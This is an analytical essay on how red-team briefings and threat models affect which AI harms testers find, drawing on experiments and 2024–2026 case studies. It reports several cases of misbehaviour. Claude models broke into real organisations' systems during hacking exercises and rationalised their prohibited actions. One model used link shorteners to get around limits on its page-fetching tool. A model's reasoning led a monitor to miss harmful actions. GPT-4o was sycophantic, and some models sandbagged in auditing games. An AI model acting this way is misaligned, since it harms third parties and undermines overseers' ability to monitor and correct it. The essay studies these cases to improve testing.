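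Much of this gap has harmless explanations. A user might flag a conversation because a program didn't run or a restaurant suggestion was dull, and red teams have little reason to test for either. Another 5% of the flagged conversations are in a cluster where the model couldn't respond, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. People also often use chatbots for advice and code, so these subjects would attract many complaints even if the model handled them well. Nobody can work out how often the model failed without knowing how many conversations went unflagged. The interface explains part of the gap too. For example, STAR's testers couldn't upload documents, and none of their conversations fell into the cluster for image analysis and software.

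Some of the flagged advice may still have been harmful. If Marigold tells a customer to take a double dose of paracetamol, that is also a bad recommendation. All three exercises asked people to make a chatbot do something wrong, which could explain why testers rarely looked for bad recommendations. Anthropic left the harm undefined, but its workers were still trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and people doing that don't usually begin by asking which sofa to buy. An open-ended briefing could also tell testers that they may write as an ordinary customer who means no harm. STAR came closest to this, because it gave testers everyday uses to imitate and sometimes asked for only a little pressure, but it also told them which rule to break.

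Complaints also miss problems that users don't notice. The woman who asks Marigold about her mole every night is grateful for every reply and has no complaint.

### Short of time

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises: Anthropic's crowdwork study, the 2023 DEF CON contest, and the testing of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and Anthropic's Claude 2. Developers more often chose a broad threat model, such as any "harmful" behaviour, than a narrow one, hoping that it would produce varied attacks. It didn't always do so, especially when testers had little time, and some testers kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to produce.

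That last observation comes from Anthropic's crowdworkers, so it is not independent of the evidence above. The review compares those workers with other kinds of tester. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept to areas where attacks worked quickly, so harder areas may have gone untested. In two of the exercises, red teaming lasted six or seven months before release. Specialists generally had fewer limits on their time, and they chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

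The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues describes a trade-off. Vague instructions avoid pushing testers towards the developer's first guesses, but they may produce findings that have little to do with how people use the product. It is hard to say whether the trade-off is as steep as it looks, because vague instructions and short sessions so often went together. None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and plenty of time. Feffer and colleagues think that such a team might explore more varied risks, because its members would feel less pressure to go for quick successes, though experts would have to help judge the results. If they are right, time limits and pay cause some of the repetition that people attribute to open-ended testing.

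### Changing only the instructions

In their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues avoid these confusions by giving every version of the instructions to the same software attacker. They started with five sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The attacker wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 resulting versions.

The best level of detail depended on the kind of harm. For harms to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest description to 15.3% with the narrowest. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest description, 16.0% with the middle one and 22.7% with the narrowest. The success rate also varied with length, at 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker draw on what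 it already knows and long ones supply enough context to build a good attack, while medium ones restrict it without helping much. Like the result on examples, the differences by length may partly reflect other features of the original texts.

If the pattern held for people, a developer could get worse results from a page of partial guidance than from a single sentence. But a model has been trained on many jailbreaks, and a crowdworker may have read none, so they would bring very different knowledge to a short instruction. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations cannot replace research with human participants, which they hope to encourage.

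Such research would not be expensive. STAR's testers and reviewers together spent 3,236 hours on 8,360 conversations, or about 23 minutes per conversation. At that rate, an experiment with two briefings and 1,000 conversations under each would take about 775 hours and cost about $15,500 at $20 an hour. That many conversations should be enough to show a large shift in the subjects testers choose, though perhaps not a change in how often they find something rare.

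## Experiments on prompting people to notice harms and defects

Some practitioners who ask users to test AI systems worry about anchoring them. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All 12 had asked users to help look for harmful behaviour in AI systems. Eight wanted better ways to guide those users, some of whom had misunderstood the task or sent reports with too little detail to act on. Six feared that too much guidance, or the wrong kind, would make users think like the company's own team. That would largely defeat the purpose, because the companies had turned to users partly to find problems their staff missed.

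One of the six practitioners was building a website where people could report problems with an unreleased chatbot, and wanted to ask specific questions, such as whether an answer was biased against Asians or women, but worried that "our questions might actually bias the users when they are finding biases". Another practitioner, however, had seen users give deeper feedback after receiving information. Users of a recommendation system gave shallow feedback until the team explained why it had designed the system that way. The users then began to ask whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all.

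These are impressions from people who run such tests. Several researchers have since run experiments that vary what people learn before they look for harms or defects. Few of the participants were attacking an AI model, so the results apply mainly to the stage when a tester decides what to try.

### Examples that users copied

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 members of the public test the image generator Stable Diffusion for harmful bias. Ten had never used such a tool. Everyone saw examples of harmful pictures, tested for 20 to 30 minutes, then tested for another 20 minutes with three aids: a side-by-side view of two sets of pictures, a sample report about an election-themed prompt, and a taxonomy of harms with an example of each.

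Two of the 11 participants looked only at the first few examples and mostly tried prompts that resembled them. A third participant said the taxonomy could "limit the kinds of responses" people came up with, because someone who feels pushed into a category may stop coming up with new ideas. A practitioner had noticed at work that a small, fixed set of examples tended to produce tests much like them.

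The researchers therefore aimed to help users start "without overly priming them towards narrow auditing directions". They replaced the taxonomy with 50 worked examples, which users saw three at a time in random order. Each example explained who might suffer and asked the user to think of similar harms to themselves or people they cared about. After a user had reported several problems about race, for example, the software favoured examples about other subjects. A separate screen showed which subjects had few reports so far.

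Forty-five students then used the finished system and filed 164 reports. Students who opened more examples filed more reports per prompt they tried (correlation 0.77). This doesn't prove that the examples helped, because keen students may have done more of both. Students who opened many examples also often submitted close variations on them. One looked at an example that compared "professional" with "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on "professional" and "unprofessional" headshots.

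The screen of neglected subjects had some effect. Twelve students said that seeing what others had reported nudged them towards less popular subjects. One chose disability for that reason, and another tried to think of subjects that weren't on the list. Even so, race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, and the stereotyping or erasure of social groups made up 80% of the tags for kinds of harm. Deng and colleagues had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the students would have covered a wider or narrower range of subjects without the aids. The session was also about bias and opened with examples of it.

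### Stories about a health system

A story gives people a situation to think about rather than a sample prompt to retype. In one typical story, an AI system flags a construction worker as at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps. His doctor ignores his explanation that he does heavy work all day and sends him for unnecessary tests.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested whether reading speculative stories widens the range of harms people think of (*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, 2025). They randomly assigned 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, to three groups of 15. Everyone attended a 15-minute tutorial that included examples of AI helping and harming people, and later described at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system. The control group did nothing in between.

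A second group first read one good and one bad story about the same health system, such as an app that infers stress from a video of someone's face. The third group spent about 15 minutes in an online discussion built around such stories. AI characters played a moderator and two experts, such as a nurse and an engineer, and participants could answer their questions or ask their own. Two annotators then sorted the harms into 17 types.

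| | No stories | Stories | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types of harm named | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest types | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

Damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy were the three most common types of harm in every group. People in all three groups named roughly four or five harms each. The stories seem to have changed which harms people thought of but hardly changed how many. An even spread over the 17 types would give an entropy of 4.09 bits.

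The gap between the last two columns depends on very few answers. Seven types of harm appeared only in the discussion group and account for 15 of its 68 harms. Without those 15, the group's entropy would be about 3.05, close to that of people who only read the stories. Two or three inventive participants could have supplied most of the 15. Zhao and colleagues report a highly significant gap between the control and discussion groups, with a test statistic of 686. A value that large is implausible for 30 people and probably reflects how often the researchers resampled the same answers. The annotators agreed only moderately about which type a harm belonged to, scoring 0.44 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement.

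A more serious problem is that participants may have listed harms they had just read or heard about. If an AI nurse mentions that a system misreads people from another culture and a participant then lists cultural harm, entropy rises even though the participant only repeated a suggestion. A later run with 150 participants simulated by a language model has the same weakness. Entropy again rose with each addition, from 1.84 to 2.21 to 3.16, but the discussion the simulated participants received already covered privacy violations and cultural bias.

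Some of the extra breadth also came from harms unrelated to health systems. The examples that Zhao and colleagues quote from the story groups include biased hiring software and sexual deepfake videos. A red team might find such off-topic harms useful or useless, depending on the product.

The control group was briefed too, since its tutorial contained examples, so the experiment compared a short briefing with longer ones. People who read stories spent roughly 5 to 10 minutes more in the session than the control group, and people who also had the discussion spent 10 to 15 minutes more. None of the participants used the system they were writing about, so nobody knows whether any of the harms would have occurred.

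### A use with and without its failure

A much larger study separated a situation from what went wrong in it, which a briefing's example usually combines. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 ways AI systems fail, and based many of them on real incidents. Each participant saw one scenario, with or without its failure, so about 20 people saw each version.

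In one scenario, a person asks Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Half the participants assigned to this scenario read only that and had to say what could go wrong. The other half also read that Waso had recommended a recipe containing nuts, without a warning. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

People tended to name the same consequences whether or not they had read about the failure. Their answers depended far more on the situation. For the recipe, the obvious consequence was that the friend would get hurt. For a trivia quiz in which Waso gets African geography wrong, people thought of wasted time, false beliefs and loss of trust, although Li and colleagues had written both scenarios to illustrate the same failure of common sense.

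Scenarios also led people to name a wider range of risks than a general question about AI's impact did. People mostly answered the general question with praise or with worries about jobs, creativity and the environment. This comparison is weaker because the general question asked for an opinion, not a list of risks.

This suggests that describing a customer's situation in a briefing may provide much of the benefit of an example without giving testers a failure to reproduce. But the survey can't show whether describing the failure itself narrows people's thinking, because participants who read about one never had to name others.

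Participants given concrete situations also overlooked some harms. Over a quarter of their answers about what could go wrong concerned made-up information, and a similar share concerned responses that were poor in some other way. Very few people mentioned malicious use or companies collecting data they shouldn't have, although some scenarios were about those problems. Li and colleagues think their wording contributed, because most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and people don't readily imagine themselves doing harm. A threat model that describes only well-meaning customers, like Marigold's, might similarly discourage testers from thinking about misuse.

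### Suggestions fitted to the product

Each person in that survey saw a single situation, whereas the tool in *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) generates many. When a developer writes a prompt for an AI application, Farsight displays news reports about related incidents. A language model also suggests possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit, delete or add to these suggestions in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, omits the diagram.

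In the test, 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, each spent up to 10 minutes listing possible harms from an AI feature that shortens emails. They then considered possible harms from a classifier that detects abusive text, using one of three aids. Groups of 14 used Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's questions for modelling harm with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, without any aid, everyone listed harms from a tool that summarises articles.

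People who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, and people who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more. Those who had used the document named 0.14 fewer.

The last task involved a different product and no tool, so participants couldn't copy the suggestions as they could in the storytelling study. They seem to have learned a way of thinking. At first, most started with what the model might get wrong, such as a bad summary. Afterwards, more of them started with who would use the feature and for what. Farsight had the largest effect on how many participants considered harm to people who don't use the product, and harms that lead to further harms.

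A longer list of harms isn't necessarily more varied, and Wang and colleagues did not measure variety. They asked seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of them authors of the paper, to rate how likely and how severe each harm was. The average ratings hardly changed after any of the aids. But the raters agreed so little (0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a similar scale to the one above) that their ratings can't show whether the extra harms were worth having.

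The result for the document is limited evidence about taxonomies. The document was long, and Wang and colleagues suspect it tired people out, since three participants did noticeably worse after reading it. It was also the same for every product, while Farsight's suggestions were tailored to the prompt. Several people liked having the taxonomy as a mental checklist, and some said it made them think more about under-represented groups.

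Farsight's stranger suggestions were sometimes the most useful. It suggested that a personnel department might use the abuse classifier to screen job applicants. Some participants doubted this, but one reasoned that a biased classifier could damage a company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Another participant combined two suggestions, about forum moderators and hate groups, and realised that moderators might receive death threats. Wang and colleagues ask how far a language model can help "without over-indexing on particular harms" and leading people to overlook others, but their experiment didn't test for that.

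### Professional attackers and code reviewers

The participants in the experiments so far were users, students and developers, and professional testers might be harder to influence. The closest experiment on professionals is *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), in which more than 130 professional red teamers attacked a computer network over two days. The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys, which are fake machines meant to waste an attacker's time, and whether they told the attackers that the defenders might be using deception.

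In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter and other researchers compared how far attackers got under different defences. Compared with a network that had neither, the combination of decoys and a warning about them hindered attackers most, even though a warning might help attackers avoid the decoys. People who know about traps probably also hesitate over real machines.

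A developer who tells testers about a safeguard could unintentionally have a similar effect if the testers start to suspect that every odd reply comes from a filter. This is a guess, because the researchers wanted to slow attackers down and measured their progress through a network, not the range of problems they found.

An experiment on code review tests more directly whether a hint about one kind of defect makes people miss other kinds. Programmers usually check one another's changes before accepting them, and a reviewer can often see earlier reviewers' comments. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review a code change and showed some of them an existing comment about a bug.

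The comment affected what reviewers found only when it concerned a kind of bug they don't usually look for. They were then more likely to find another bug of that kind and no less likely to find other kinds. Although about 70% of these developers had shown availability bias (judging by whatever comes to mind most easily) in a separate psychological test, the comment did not measurably worsen their reviews.

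### When information widens a search

Spadini and colleagues' result suggests that the best example for a briefing is one that testers would not have thought of. Marigold's example, about a second dose of paracetamol, is on a subject that already had to take up three of the testers' five days. An example in which a customer with poor English gets a vaguer answer than a fluent speaker does might do more good, because testers could easily neglect that harm even though it was on the list.

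But reading a code change is very different from red-teaming a chatbot. A reviewer can read every line, so looking harder for one kind of bug need not mean missing another. A red team can try only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, and following up an unusual example leaves less time for everything else. So a hint that doesn't make code reviewers miss other bugs could still narrow a red team's work.

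An example probably also narrows people's answers more when it is easy to copy. The student who went from hairstyles to headshots only had to change a word, as did Anthropic's crowdworkers, who reused a template for insults. Turning the story of the construction worker into a prompt takes more work, and a reader might take several ideas from it, such as a doctor who trusts the machine too much or a measurement that suits office workers. This would explain why one good and one bad story widened people's answers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, while the first few sample prompts narrowed some people's answers in the *WeAudit* study. The two studies also differed in task, participants and measurements, so the explanation remains untested.

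Showing testers several varied examples is probably safer than showing them one, because testers who copy the examples will then cover more ground. The research on design fixation doesn't establish this, and neither does the *WeAudit* study, because its students chose how many examples to open. An experiment would have to randomly assign people to see one example or ten.

Category lists are good for assigning testers subjects that somebody has already named, but they seem less useful for thinking of new ones. STAR's testers covered demographic groups fairly evenly because software assigned the groups from a list. A list did little to help the Google employees imagine harms, though, and the students with shortened fault trees failed to recall the missing branches. Situations look more promising for helping testers think of new subjects, especially if they include customers, bystanders and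 people with bad intentions.

None of these experiments would have detected the worst kind of anchoring, in which a briefing adds a few ideas and suppresses better ones that it never mentions. A breadth score rises when participants repeat harms from a story, even if they have stopped thinking for themselves. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by switching to a new product for the last task, and Spadini and colleagues by counting other kinds of bugs. A trial of two red-team briefings could do the same by separately counting the failures that neither briefing mentions.

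## Failures that no briefing described

A trial that counts the failures neither briefing mentions needs a rule for what qualifies. Few failures are completely missing from a briefing, because briefings often describe part of a failure, such as the harm but not the behaviour that causes it, or a behaviour but not who it hurts. Developers miss these partly described failures too, so the four kinds below include them.

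### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes a harm fits no category in the taxonomy. For example, none of the four harms on Marigold's list covers the case of the woman who keeps asking about her mole.

Sometimes the harm is on the list but the policy doesn't forbid the behaviour. Marigold's briefing listed "failure to recognise an emergency", yet no rule stopped the chatbot from recommending an antacid to a man with chest pain. An AI model can also exploit a gap like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) quotes an example from simulated tests, in which a model set aside a prohibition on the grounds that "publishing a package to a registry isn't really 'attacking' the registry". (A registry is a public library of software that other people's computers download from.)

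A threat model that covers only attackers can miss harm to ordinary users. Suppose a bank tells its testers to pose as fraudsters who know an elderly customer's name and phone number. Each time the chatbot refuses to unlock the account, the testers record a pass. A real 80-year-old customer who has forgotten her security answer gets the same refusal on the day her rent is due. The testers miss this failure because the bank didn't ask anyone to pose as a customer like her.

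Finally, a tester may notice something and have no way to report it. Suppose a tester feels that Marigold becomes more flattering as an evening goes on. The form asks for one prompt, one reply and one of the four harms, so she doesn't report it.

### A voice the testers recognised

OpenAI caught one failure that its threat model had only partly described. When it added spoken conversation to GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on the model from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases. In the first, 10 testers used an early version that could handle only single exchanges, and in the last, 65 used the iPhone app. OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and attack the safeguards, focusing on what speech had added.

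OpenAI already expected people to misuse artificial voices. Its earlier Voice Engine could copy a speaker from a short recording, which might help a fraudster impersonate someone, and impersonation was among the subjects the testers covered. But in rare cases the model imitated the user's own voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues relate this to the risk of fraud but also treat it as a user experience problem, since OpenAI wanted the assistant to keep to its preset voices. A tester who looked only for prohibited uses would have had nothing to report, because the user had done nothing wrong.

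OpenAI then trained the model on the preset voices and built a separate classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match. In the company's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

This case supports giving testers open-ended instructions and telling them about a new ability without naming a harm, as Anthropic could have done with code in 2022. But the voice was unusually easy to notice, because people who hear their own voice coming out of a phone know that something is wrong, even without training or a definition of harm.

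The number of testers probably mattered as well. Suppose the model imitated the user once in every 1,000 conversations. A single tester who held 50 conversations would have had a 5% chance of hearing it, while 100 such testers would together have had a 99% chance. With that many conversations, a much narrower briefing might have led to the same discovery, as long as testers still talked to the model aloud.

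### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released another update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the new version of GPT-4o. Experienced model designers talked with it in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", judging whether it seemed helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Even so, OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, as some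 testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. This suggests that the testers didn't name the problem, but it doesn't settle whether anyone had asked them to look for it.

Some testers said the model felt slightly off, but the other evidence was reassuring. Automated tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its launch checks. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it does not mention any for this update in its account.

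The company therefore had to decide whether a feeling was enough reason to hold back an update. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

This case shows two of the four gaps. The blocking tests were mostly designed around an attacker, but the people harmed were ordinary users who wanted advice. OpenAI reports that its newer tests include long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. The testers' unease also carried little weight, although in this case the decision-makers did hear about it.

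A better briefing might have helped somewhat. With sycophancy on their list, testers could have reported a possible breach of the Model Spec, which is harder to set aside than a feeling. But they already knew the Model Spec well, so a reminder might have changed nothing. The decision to release the update looks like the larger cause, because the warning arrived in time and OpenAI gave more weight to users' preferences. A few more weeks of the same tests would probably have produced more good results, since they weren't measuring sycophancy, though Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* may be right to conclude that the company released the update prematurely.

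Whether OpenAI should have acted on its testers' hunch depends on how often testers have one about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 updates are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. They will flag 40 harmful updates and 190 harmless ones, so only about one flagged update in six is harmful. Cancelling every flagged update would usually be a mistake, but a one-in-six chance of harm could still justify delaying a launch for a few days to find out what the testers had sensed. These rates are invented, and OpenAI could hardly have known the real ones, because it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the previous year.

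OpenAI handled a smaller oddity somewhat better. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in replies asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

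No sensible taxonomy of harms would include goblins, but the researcher could report mentions of them because colleagues were already counting words and could add two to the list. The result prompted little action at first because the level didn't look especially alarming. Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The habit had also spread to replies that didn't use that personality. By the time staff found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training.

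### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

Two disclosures in 2026 concern serious harms, and in both a developer acknowledges what it had not been looking for. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. A September assessment added a fourth incident. In each exercise, the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which computers were part of the exercise. In the worst incident, a model uploaded harmful code to a public software library, and real systems installed it.

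These exercises measure whether a model can break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The people running them had good reason to check whether the model succeeded, but probably less reason to check whose computers it had used. Before a release, Anthropic also audits its models' behavior with software that puts them in invented situations designed to draw out misconduct. Anthropic writes that this testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The company also had not closely tracked what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions.

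The list of behaviours had fewer gaps than the list of situations. Earlier audits had found milder versions of the same conduct. For example, a model in a simulated business called price-fixing unethical and then rationalised doing it. The incidents also involved a harm that a threat model built around attackers would leave out. Developers test hacking ability largely because a criminal might use the model, but here no criminal was involved, and the model itself harmed strangers while trying to finish its task.

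Anthropic's own records contained evidence of the incidents, but nobody noticed one from January 2026 until August. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four incidents and no others as serious.

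Once Anthropic had written a scenario based on the incidents, the behaviour was easy to find. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates don't show that the auditors should have found the problem before release, because they wrote the scenario knowing what had happened. Before July, it was one of countless scenarios that somebody might have tried. The auditing software also actively pushed the models towards misconduct, so Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

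The incidents began with a configuration error, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. The briefing is therefore a weak explanation for them. The gap in the auditors' scenarios explains only why the company didn't know beforehand how its models would behave when such an error occurred.

A decision during training also contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, where the model was rewarded for accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. As with GPT-4o, a clear preference for the version people enjoyed using outweighed a faint warning. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks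 a mistake.

A separate test shows how a false description can affect a reviewer. Anthropic ran a model that monitors for dangerous conduct over the transcript of the worst incident. When the transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The misleading description came from the model under test, not from a briefing, and the reviewer was software, but a person whose briefing describes an exercise as sealed off from the internet might easily overlook the same evidence.

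Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that it should not have inferred so much from what the models wrote. OpenAI published its account of the sycophancy update within a week of the rollback and calls part of that account an early assessment, so its explanation deserves the same caution.

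Milder surprises have followed in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

### A route that the threat model left out

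The other 2026 disclosure concerns biological weapons, which Anthropic had put near the top of its list of dangers for years. Its classifiers are supposed to block requests for help making them, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises the company's account. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and held some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

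Anthropic later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". So the harm was on the list and a safeguard existed, but the threat model omitted this route to the harm. According to Anthropic, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming job would have been enough to use this route.

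It is hard to blame the testers or their instructions for this. The people who attacked the classifiers were working where the classifiers were switched on, and more skill would not have helped them discover a platform where they were off. Unlike in the GPT-4o update, nobody seems to have had a warning to pass on, since the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging. The omission was in the company's own risk assessment, from which it also drew its priorities.

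Anthropic checked the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. An AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 others. The Next Web reports that Anthropic still thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely, and that it has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

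### How far testers should be from the developer

People who helped build a system may share the assumptions behind its threat model. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief published by the research institute Data & Society, Friedler, Singh and colleagues warn that a closed exercise, such as one conducted only by a company's engineers, needs extra care to include people "far enough from the creation of the system" to find failures that nobody expected.

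Some of these cases support the argument that distance from the developer helps people notice failures. Outside testers heard the voice imitation, users complained about overfamiliar replies before OpenAI counted the mentions of goblins, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because of what had happened at another company. The sycophancy case fits the argument less well. The people closest to the model felt uneasy about it, while the users in the trial, who had no part in making it, liked it. Those users were having ordinary conversations and sometimes saying which reply they preferred. Nobody had asked them to look for harm, and a flattering reply is pleasant to receive. Distance from the developer seems to help mainly when the person is also looking for problems.

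Friedler and colleagues also watched the 2023 contest at DEF CON. They conclude that the contest "precluded the possibility of finding unknown unknowns" because the organisers had fixed the 21 tasks in advance. This goes a little too far, since the organisers did learn something unexpected by reading across the tasks. But the contestants had little reason to pursue anything outside the list.

The same brief recommends red teaming mainly for flaws everyone can agree on, such as a revealed credit card number, and describes it as less effective for contested ideas like fairness. That advice is hard to combine with a search for the unexpected, because people may not yet agree on whether an unfamiliar behaviour is a flaw. Listeners could agree that the voice from the phone was the user's, but it is much harder to agree on when a friendly chatbot has become too friendly, or how many times Marigold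 should reassure a woman about the same mole.

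## How to keep a briefed team looking beyond the briefing

Now that OpenAI knows a model can become too eager to please, it can test for that. To help testers find failures nobody has thought of yet, a developer can choose when testers read the briefing, which testers read it, how to word it, and what happens to reports that don't fit it. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on human red teams, so most of the evidence comes from software auditors and from crowdworkers who attacked older kinds of AI.

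### Testing before reading the briefing

The simplest method is to let testers use the product for a few hours before they see the list of harms. Marigold's testers could spend their first morning with the app, the rules of conduct and one sentence about what the chatbot is for. Before lunch, each would hand in written notes on what went wrong and what else could go wrong, because a tester who later finds that an idea isn't on the list may drop it without telling anyone.

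*DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) describes a half-day conference tutorial in which participants attack chatbots in pairs without restrictions, then in pairs on a specific risk, and finally in larger groups on whatever they like. After each round, everyone discusses which techniques worked and which topics produced bad behaviour. The last round may matter as much as the first, because people return to open testing with techniques they learned from each other and from testing a specific risk.

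The organisers had led the exercise twice before and were pleased with how engaged people were, but they don't report what anyone found. The unrestricted round follows 90 minutes of teaching on risk taxonomies, earlier contests and attack strategies, so participants have already been partly briefed. A developer that wants fresh ideas should hold the unrestricted round before both the training and the list.

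Exploring first can also change what a team counts as a failure. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) wanted to train software to make GPT-3 write false statements. They first collected statements from the model and added a third label, "neither", to "true" and "false", because many statements were opinions or were too vague or obscure to judge. Of the 20,000 statements that contractors labelled, 18% were classed as "neither", including those on which two contractors gave opposite answers.

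Casper and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier that signaled success to the attack software. The software learned to ask about American politics and drew out statements on themes common in misinformation. With a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims, the software learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier scored as false. A team that accepted that dataset's definition of falsehood would have recorded many successes but learned almost nothing from them. The researchers had already chosen to study falsehood, though, so their result is better evidence for exploring before defining a harm than for exploring before choosing one.

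A tester can also become anchored during free testing time, for example on her first good jailbreak, and reading the briefing at lunchtime might get her to move on.

### Leaving some testers unbriefed

A developer may want a few testers who never see the list of priority risks, because testers can't unread it. Researchers have used auditing games to study whether such people can find a hidden problem. In these games, one group trains a model to have a secret flaw, and other people who don't know what it is try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, meaning that it pursued high scores in training instead of what its developers wanted. Three of the four teams detected it.

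The result is encouraging, but players in an auditing game know they are looking for something hidden. A red team without that knowledge might stop sooner and reasonably conclude that the model is fine. In another game, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs couldn't tell which ones.

Even without a list of risks, an auditor can get hints from its instructions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an AI auditor to describe whatever it found in its own words, but also told it that the model might have exactly one inserted behaviour and that it should commit to the most likely one even if the evidence was weak. An auditor with those instructions is unlikely to report two problems.

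Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a test of anchoring, although the testers were software. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With only a chat interface, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when it could also read summaries of 50 conversations produced by Petri, an auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly give a model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

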